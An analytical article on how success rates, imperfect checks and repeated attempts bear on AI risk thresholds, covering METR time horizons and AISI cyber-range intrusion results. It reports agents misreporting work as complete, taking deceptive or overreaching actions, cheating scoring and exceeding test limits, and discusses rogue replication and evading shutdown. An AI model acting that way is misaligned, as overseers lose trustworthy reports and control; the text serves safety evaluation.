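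*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this limit widely known under the paper's original title, *Inference Scaling FLaws*. The researchers had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

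Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. The share of wrong programs also grew as Stroebl and colleagues allowed more attempts per task, because models solved the easy tasks early and the later passes came mostly from hard ones. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing was free.

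That low limit depends on how much someone loses by acting on a false success. A company that installs faulty software may lose far more than it saved by not hiring a programmer. A thief who tries a stolen password that doesn't work may lose only a few seconds, and so has much less reason to stop after five attempts. The limit also disappears if the test never accepts a failed attempt. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, which verifies each step of a mathematical proof. If such a test wrongly rejects some good results, the agent only needs to make more attempts.

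Later work has got more from imperfect tests, though the limit remains. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found that when a model generated many answers and checked them itself, results kept improving with more answers and more checking. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed o1-Preview, a stronger reasoning model. Better checking by the same model can therefore partly substitute for an outside test.

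Iyengar found that checks often share the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges. When most judges accept a wrong answer, adding judges to a majority vote makes its acceptance more likely. Extra votes lowered the best achievable share of real successes on those problems, but not on a set of difficult science questions. On another set of problems, an older model gave at least one right answer for 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for about 43%.

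Iyengar also devised a method for dividing a fixed budget among more attempts, different models and more checking. In tests on mathematics, science and programming, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division. The method needs a sample of attempts whose true outcomes are already known, which is easy to get for programming exercises but much harder for someone attempting a harm that has never happened.

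### Agents as judges of their own work

An agent could try to judge whether an attempt worked by reviewing it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 software tasks and three models that newer models have since surpassed. After an agent finished a repair, another agent built on the same model read the code, without seeing the test results, and estimated the chance that the repair was correct.

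| Model | Repairs that were correct | Average estimate | Chance of rating a correct repair above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Overconfidence alone would matter little for choosing among results, because someone could pick the one with the highest estimate. But the last column shows that the reviewers rated the correct repair above the wrong one barely more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Telling them to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of wrong repairs that they rated at least 70% likely to be correct from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for correct and wrong repairs, so it made the reviewer more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

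Agents also often report success when they have failed. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures were false reports of success. Language models acting as judges often missed these failures because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a coding agent's report and the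 agent admitted it was wrong. The most common fault, at 69.3%, was overstated success.

These studies concern ordinary work, but someone who uses agents to cause harm would have the same difficulty. Suppose ten of a thousand attempts succeed, and the agents falsely report success in half of the others. The person running them would receive 505 reports of success, of which only about 2% are true. That person could confirm a theft of money by checking the bank balance, but would have no such check for the design of something that nobody has yet built.

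### When the world does the checking

Whether a harmful plan needs a signal of which attempts will work depends on how many of them someone can carry out. A swindler can send a false invoice to a thousand companies without knowing which will pay, and being bad at predicting this does not lower the chance that at least one will.

Suppose a group has a hundred designs for a device but only enough money to build one, and each design independently has a 1% chance of working. If the group cannot tell good designs from bad, its chance of success is 1%, however many designs an agent produces. With a test that passes every working design but also 5% of the failures, the chance rises to about 17%. With a perfect test, it would be 63%.

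Even a poor test helps if the group can build several designs. On average, about six of the hundred will pass, and building every one that passes gives the same 63% chance of success as building all hundred. The 17% limit applies only if the group has to stop after building one design that passed. When a false success does little harm to the people searching and they can try again, a faulty test reduces the work of searching without limiting the chance of eventual success.

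An agent needs a signal to learn from failure, even when every attempt goes ahead. Suppose exactly one of a hundred approaches works. An agent that picks at random each time and learns nothing needs a hundred tries on average. If it can see that an approach has failed and rule it out, it needs about 50. If the approaches are ordered, say from lowest to highest temperature, and each failure shows whether the right one is higher or lower, it needs at most seven.

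An agent can learn more from a failed attempt when it can tell why the attempt failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made repeated attempts at biological weapons but could not see why they failed, so each failure did little to improve the next attempt.

A false signal can be worse for learning than no signal. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that build on their own discoveries, shows that if the rate of false positives stays fixed, such a system can accept invalid results faster than it adds new genuine ones. It then uses the invalid results to generate its next ideas and repeats the errors. A person who runs a thousand independent attempts avoids this problem but gives up the chance to improve from one attempt to the next.

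### Where success is easy to see

Software gives unusually good signals of whether an attempt has worked. A program can run a test in seconds at almost no cost, and can usually restore the earlier state if something goes wrong. If an agent attempts one step a minute, the 20-step job takes 40 minutes when it can keep completed steps. If it has to start over after each failure, a single agent would need about four years, but with a thousand copies working separately, the first would finish in about a day and a half on average. The main weakness is that a test may measure the wrong thing, as in the example of the positive numbers.

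Physical and biological work is slower, and spending more money can speed it up only to a limited extent. If each attempt at a step takes a week, the same 40 attempts take about nine months, even with a perfect signal. Signals are also harder to interpret. An experiment may fail because the plan was wrong, a material was impure, someone made a mistake or an instrument was faulty. An agent that only gives advice has to rely on what people in the laboratory notice and report. A simulation can provide faster answers, but they are only as accurate as its model of the real process.

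In persuasion, how easily an agent can tell that an attempt has worked depends on its aim. A fraudster learns that a victim has believed a story when the money arrives. A campaign that wants to change votes cannot see how any individual voted, and people may change their minds for unrelated reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting that its messages moved support from 50% to 51%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would have to compare about 39,000 people who received the messages with as many who did not. The messages might still work, but the agent writing them would learn very slowly which ones did.

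An opponent can deliberately fake signs of success. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into each of a thousand real computers, and the defenders add 90 decoys that always appear to fall. The intruder will see about a hundred apparent successes, of which about ten are real. The decoys prevent none of the harm done by the break-ins themselves, but an intruder that wants to find and steal something valuable must now work out which successes are real. The absence of an alarm is also ambiguous, because the intruder may have escaped notice or a security team may be quietly watching it.

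Evidence from early 2026 fits this comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The study used information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.

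METR's examples of tasks whose results are easy to check are rewriting existing programs, finding security flaws and making software run more efficiently. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The original program provides a clear standard, because a faithful copy gives the same output for the same input. Agents completed MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

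The finding does not prove that better signals caused the better results. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks with automatic checks, so the models may have had more useful practice at them. Judgment and stealth may be harder for other reasons too. Whether the cause is better signals or more practice, we should expect models to perform better on tasks that are easy to check, and their success on those tasks is probably a poor guide to how they perform where nobody can check progress.

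METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. A signal that is easy to check may also be easy to fake, so an agent may learn to pass the check without learning to do the job.

Many harmful plans combine steps that an agent can check with steps that it cannot. Suppose the last five steps of the 20-step job depend on deceiving an opponent, and the agent learns only at the end whether all five have worked. If any has failed, it must start from the beginning. Each run takes 35 step attempts on average, 30 for the 15 steps it can check and five for the rest. Only one run in 32 succeeds, so the job takes an average of 1,120 step attempts instead of 40. METR made a similar distinction when it judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

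## Which success rate a task-horizon risk indicator should use

The time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Some researchers also treat it as a warning of danger, because some long tasks could do serious harm. The horizon depends heavily on which success rate is used. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and a little over one hour at 80%. An employer who needs reliable work can therefore give it only short tasks, while a criminal who can make a hundred attempts can consider tasks much longer than 12 hours.

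### How METR measures the horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

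Agents then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted success rate is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^s).

T50 is the 50% horizon, and the slope s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of T50 and s that make the agent's actual results most probable. The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the same two numbers:

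Tq = T50 × (1/q − 1)^(1/s).

For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, the curve predicts success 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, 20% on eight-hour tasks and 10% on 18-hour tasks.

METR chose a 50% success rate for its main figure because that point on the curve is the easiest to estimate. Tasks near the 50% horizon produce plenty of successes and failures, so a few odd results have little effect on the estimate. METR added the 80% horizon mainly to check the trend.

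One could calculate a horizon for a lower success rate from the formula, but it would add almost no new information. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, warns that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately. The ratio of the 20% horizon to T50 always equals the ratio of T50 to the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gives a 20% horizon above 100 hours, although METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

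Because of this link between the two ends of the curve, failures on short tasks can make an agent look more capable of very long ones. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its performance strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. In the original data, the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which also raised its predictions for very long tasks.

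METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its researcher estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each approximate length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. False successes would inflate horizons at very low success rates. If an agent could cheat the scoring on 1% of tasks at every length, its 1% horizon would have no limit.

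METR's suite also has too few hard tasks to measure long time horizons reliably. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

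A newer set of tasks extends the range. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more of them are open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

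### What the horizon would be at low success rates

METR does not measure how long a task an agent can complete 1% of the time. Estimating that length requires extending a curve beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

The simplest choice is the constant-hazard model, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of fatal failure in each unit of task length, like a radioactive atom that is equally likely to decay in any minute. If the agent gets through two hours of work half the time, it gets through four hours a quarter of the time and six hours an eighth of the time. The horizon at success rate q is then

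Tq = T50 × ln(1/q) / ln 2.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard curve in survival analysis that lets the chance of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found that it fell for every model, so an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next. The Weibull horizon for success rate q is T50 × (ln(1/q) / ln 2)^(1/c). The shape parameter c is 1 for a constant hazard, about 0.6 for most AI agents, and about 0.37 for the people METR tested, whose success falls off more slowly on very long tasks.

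The table compares these curves with METR's logistic curve at a slope of 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the measure, had almost exactly that ratio, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 × T50 | 0.15 × T50 | 0.25 × T50 |
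| 50% | T50 | T50 | T50 |
| 10% | 3.3 × T50 | 7.4 × T50 | 9 × T50 |
| 1% | 6.6 × T50 | 23 × T50 | 99 × T50 |
| 0.1% | 10 × T50 | 46 × T50 | 999 × T50 |

At an 80% success rate, the time horizons predicted by the constant-hazard model and the logistic curve differ by about a factor of two, which hardly matters given the uncertainty in the measurements. At 0.1% they differ by a factor of a hundred. That rate matters to someone who can make a thousand independent attempts, because they would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a thousand attempts could complete a job of three working weeks according to the constant-hazard model, or about six working years according to the logistic curve.

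The data are not enough to tell which curve is right. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks not used to fit them, Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, a result Nguyen and Fithian reproduced. But those tests mostly compare the curves where their predictions are similar. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an eight-hour task, the logistic curve predicts 11% success and the constant-hazard model predicts 0.4%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models at the time had a success rate under 10% on tasks longer than about four hours, which is consistent with either prediction.

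Even if the logistic curve is right, the 1% horizon is uncertain. If the 80% horizon is twice as long as METR estimated and the 50% horizon is unchanged, the 1% horizon shrinks by a factor of ten. An error of that size is realistic, since METR found that reasonable alternative fits raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also gives an average slope for METR's original suite that is gentler than the one in the table. With that slope, the 10% horizon is about 13 times T50 and the 1% horizon about 200 times.

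Errors in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The choice of success rate therefore affects when a warning comes more than it affects how fast the trend rises. Suppose horizons double every four months and the curves keep their shape. The 1% horizon then reaches any given length about 11 months before the 50% horizon with a constant hazard, and more than two years before it with the logistic curve. A developer who waits for the 50% horizon to reach the length of a dangerous task could be late by either amount, if attackers can make enough attempts to exploit a 1% success rate.

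### One long task or many

The constant-hazard model and the logistic curve could both be right, because the first may describe a single task and the second an average over many. Suppose an agent's chance of fatal failure per hour, or hazard, is constant within each task but varies between tasks. The average success rate then falls more slowly with length than the rate on a typical task, because most of the remaining successes come from tasks with low hazards. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution, in which low hazards are the most common, the average is exactly the logistic curve with a slope of 1.

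In that case, repeated attempts at one task help far less than the logistic curve suggests. On tasks 999 times as long as T50, the agent succeeds in 0.1% of attempts. If every such task had a 0.1% success rate, a thousand attempts at each would solve 63% of them. But if the successes come mainly from a few forgiving tasks, a thousand attempts at each would solve fewer than 1%. A thousand attempts at each task would solve at least half of the tasks only if they were no more than about 11 times as long as T50, which is almost the same limit as the constant-hazard model gives.

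This explanation has some support, because GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed others, which shows that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But nobody has shown that the hazard on each task is constant, and agents that can check and save their progress would do better than the calculation implies. For repeated attempts at one target, about ten times T50 seems a more sensible guess than a thousand times. The longer figure applies to someone who can try a thousand different tasks once each and needs only one to succeed.

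A check METR made in late 2025 gives a rough idea of what several attempts can achieve. For each task, METR took the result of the best-performing agent, and it treated these results as the work of one composite agent. The composite had a 50% horizon of about ten hours, compared with two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model METR was evaluating. METR warned that the composite benefits from luck and may include runs in which an agent cheated, and thought nobody could build an agent nearly as good if it had only one attempt per task. Someone who can try several agents and recognise a success is not limited to one attempt.

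### Setting the bar from the number of attempts

A developer does not have to settle the shape of the curve to choose a suitable success rate. It can start from a particular harmful outcome and work back to a success bar, which is the per-attempt success rate above which it should treat that outcome as achievable. The bar depends on how many attempts people could afford, k, and on the highest overall chance of success that the developer would tolerate, P. If attempts are independent,

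bar = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k).

Suppose an attempt costs $50 and the people who might try it have $5,000 between them, so k is 100. If the developer would accept up to a 50% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, the threshold for the success rate per attempt is 0.7%, and an agent that fails 99 times out of 100 exceeds it. A 50% chance is far too high for a disaster. If the developer would accept only a 5% chance, the threshold is 0.05%, or one success in about 2,000 attempts.

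The number of attempts, k, has to include those of everyone who might try. If 20 groups could each make 100 attempts, k is 2,000, and the success rate per attempt needed for a 50% chance of at least one success falls to 0.03%. Shared causes of failure raise the required rate. If 100 attempts are so alike that they amount to only ten independent ones, it rises to 6.7%. A cautious developer would need good evidence before assuming this, because an attacker can vary the attempts by using different models or targets.

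Testers should then measure success on tasks that resemble the feared outcome. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Horizons may also be much shorter in real work than in tests. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark may be a fair guide if the feared outcome is a software task with a clear test of success, but for most other outcomes a general horizon is weak evidence of whether an agent is above the bar.

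Another proposal is to compare agents with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR's human testers were unreliable on long tasks, with a fitted success rate of about 22% at 16 hours. It estimates that GPT-5 was more reliable than those testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, twice the model's 50% horizon. METR gives the human results little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The comparison helps in deciding when an agent could replace an employee, but it makes a poor safety threshold. A person can attempt a two-day job only a few times a week, whereas ten copies of an agent with the same 22% success rate could attempt it at once and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

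### Showing that a success rate is below the bar

A developer that sets a bar of 0.7% also needs to show that its agent is below it. If the agent fails all of n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a bar of 0.7%, testers need about 430 failures in a row. By the same arithmetic, an attacker whose agent has a success rate of p per attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success after about 3/p attempts.

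| Attempts people could afford | Tolerable overall chance | Success bar | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6.7% | about 43 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.69% | about 430 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.069% | about 4,300 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.51% | about 580 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.051% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.0051% | about 58,000 |

To rule out an even chance, testers have to make 4.3 times as many attempts as the people they are worried about, and to rule out a 5% chance, 58 times as many. If they see one success, they need even more runs, nearly 700 in total, to be equally confident that the rate is below the 0.7% bar.

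This is far beyond normal practice. A full METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs across its task suite and typically lasts one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious results. Under the strictest bar in the table, testing for one outcome would take as many runs as 58 such evaluations.

The runs also have to represent what an attacker could do. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex software, it estimated a 50% horizon of less than an hour, compared with two hours and 42 minutes in METR's own setup. Hundreds of failures with the worse setup would not show that the model was safe with the better one. Failures would also be weak evidence of safety if the model was failing on purpose, although METR saw no sign of this.

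Testers can save runs by measuring a job in stages. Suppose a job has four stages, and the agent succeeds at each one 30% of the time when given a correct result from the previous stage. Its chance of completing the whole job is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, just above the bar of 0.7%. A few dozen runs per stage would be enough to show that the agent is somewhere near the bar, although testers might never see it finish the job. They could not be sure which side of the bar it was on, because a true rate of 25% per stage would give only 0.4%. Starting each stage from a correct result may also make that stage easier than in a real attempt.

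In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each of many requests to a model produces a particular harmful response. They track how the highest of these chances grows as they add requests, then extrapolate to up to a thousand times as many. This method suits a model that answers millions of people, where a developer's main worry may be the single worst request. It is harder to apply to agents, because each attempt can involve hours of work and testers cannot easily collect enough attempts to see a pattern.

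### What developers and evaluators have chosen

In Anthropic's autonomy tests of 2023 and 2024, a task reportedly counted as passed once a model succeeded on 10% of attempts. That is much stricter than a 50% horizon, since an agent can count as capable even if it usually fails. But an agent with a 10% success rate has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. If someone could make a hundred attempts, the 10% bar would be about 14 times too high, even if a 50% chance of at least one success were the tolerable limit.

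For some hacking exercises, OpenAI has reported whether a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. This score includes the effect of repetition directly, so nobody has to convert it from an average, but it applies only to the number of attempts tested.

METR used the 50% horizon in its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This makes sense for the two dangers it considered, because both require agents that work well most of the time. One was that AI might speed up AI research more than tenfold. That would require people to spend at most a tenth as long on the same work as before. METR argued that in some areas, just reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes longer than that, so agents would have to be reliable enough to do nearly all the engineering without close checking.

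The other danger was rogue replication, in which AI systems get and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and avoid being shut down. The agents would have to keep going while police and fraud investigators looked for them, so METR expected them to need much greater reliability at complex operations. It also noted that agents which could solve many hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when running a vending machine or organising a simple party.

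METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months if the trend continued. Its worst-case estimate was a 50% horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. It judged that neither danger was likely at that level. GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks about a work week long, so developers can no longer rely on that 20-hour limit. They need direct evidence that their agents lack the reliability or judgment to cause these outcomes.

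In its November 2026 update, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models' long horizons on checkable software tasks do not yet extend to all the work of a research laboratory.

But a low success rate is enough for some research. If an agent proposes a thousand ways to train models more cheaply and a quick experiment can identify the one that works, the developer loses only computing time on the other 999. A developer that looks only at 80% horizons could therefore miss an acceleration in research that comes from this kind of search.

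Anthropic avoids the choice of success rate by measuring the pace of research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that under the company's July 2026 policy, AI research passes a threshold when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to it. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not from extra computing power or other resources. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

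This works for research because progress builds up over months and a company can observe it, whether it comes from reliable work, lucky searches or both. It gives no equivalent warning of a one-off event such as a major theft or attack, because the first observable success would be the harm itself. For those outcomes, developers still have to estimate the success rate of single attempts in advance.

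## Success counts from simulated and real network intrusions

Testers have begun to measure directly how often an AI agent breaks into a computer network in a single attempt. Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, gives an agent a goal such as taking control of the network, and counts the attempts that reach that goal.

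### Three simulated networks

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack on this network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes).

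AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

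The newer version was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the task as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck in the network's section of ordinary computers, before reaching the industrial equipment.

Zero Energy, a harder network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, has no planted route for agents to find, unlike AISI's earlier networks. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. An agent succeeds if it gains administrative control of the research systems.

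AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Network | Model | Successes | True rates that fit the result |
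|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% or more |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% or more |

The last column gives the range of success rates compatible with the observed number of successes. It excludes rates so low that they would produce at least that number less than 5% of the time, and rates so high that they would produce that number or fewer less than 5% of the time.

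These attempts cost little. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. On the earlier networks, a run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

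The cheaper models did not get as far. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a cheaper agent can fail more often and still cost the same per success. Suppose an $85 attempt succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs about $283 on average. An agent that costs $1.19 per attempt would match that with a success rate of 0.42%, and at that rate, ten attempts would all fail 96% of the time. Ten failures therefore can't establish that DeepSeek V4-Pro has no chance of finishing, though that may be the case.

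### What ten attempts can show

At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. But three successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that the true rate is 30%. It could be 9%, which would give another ten attempts about a 60% chance of at least one success, or 61%, which would make at least one success almost certain.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones doubled from three to six between versions, but if the nine successes had been spread at random across the 20 attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them 18% of the time. A real improvement is still likely, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower and the research group Epoch AI describes it as much stronger than the early one. For GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the technology news site The Decoder reported an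 AISI result of 2 successes in 10 attempts, and AISI later published a figure of 3 in 10. That difference is too small to mean much.

Zero successes are even easier to misread. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten failures in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, though the rate is probably lower.

The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, because even 12 failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%. AISI also noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

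Twelve successes out of 12 do not show near-perfect reliability either, because an agent with a 78% success rate would achieve that 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's figure also depends on whether a twelfth attempt, which an infrastructure fault cut short, counts as a failure. If it does, the lowest success rate that fits the result falls from 76% to 66%. The difference matters little to an attacker who needs one success, since even at 66% two independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. An employer who needs a hundred correct jobs in a row would need far more evidence than 12 successes.

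Testers can also miss rare behaviour they were not looking for. When AISI reviewed 122 runs on its cyber ranges, it found ten in which agents had gone beyond the limits of the test. Only one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol did so, so a reviewer who checked ten of those 35 at random would have had a 71% chance of missing it.

The same review shows why testers should not treat every recorded event as separate evidence. AISI listed 19 actions beyond the limits, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they provide little evidence of how often other agents would start something similar.

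### From occasional to regular success

In a job with many steps, small improvements at each step can turn occasional success into regular success. If an agent has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps, that chance must be 96.3% for the agent to finish the job 30% of the time, 98.4% for 60%, and 99.7% for 90%. This is only a rough model of The Last Ones. It predicts that an agent with a 30% chance of finishing would complete about 18 steps on average, while Mythos Preview completed 22.

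A developer with a success threshold of 10% would probably have treated The Last Ones as achievable after AISI's first result in April. A threshold of 50% would have delayed that warning by only about a month, until AISI reported the newer version's 6 in 10. In June, however, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on a separate set of simulated networks, found that their results varied greatly from run to run and that they were still far from reliable at carrying out a whole attack.

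On Zero Energy, AISI saw no period of occasional success. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, and both Astra models were succeeding every time by November. The constant-hazard model would suggest a slower change. For an agent's success rate on a task to rise from 10% to 90% under that model, its time horizon must double about four and a half times, which would take 16 months at a recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling.

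One possible explanation is that success on Zero Energy depended on finding a route through the network that nobody had planted. A model will fail however often it tries unless it can find such a route, in which case it may succeed nearly every time. If so, a low success bar gives little advance warning on such targets, because the success rate jumps from near zero to near 100% between one model and the next. The earlier warning came from an easier network, The Last Ones, which a model had first completed seven months before.

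GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so it would meet a required success rate of 1%, 10% or 50%. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability partly as being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The definition does not state how often the model must succeed. That omission would have made an agent with one success in 12 attempts hard to classify, but it makes no practical difference for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

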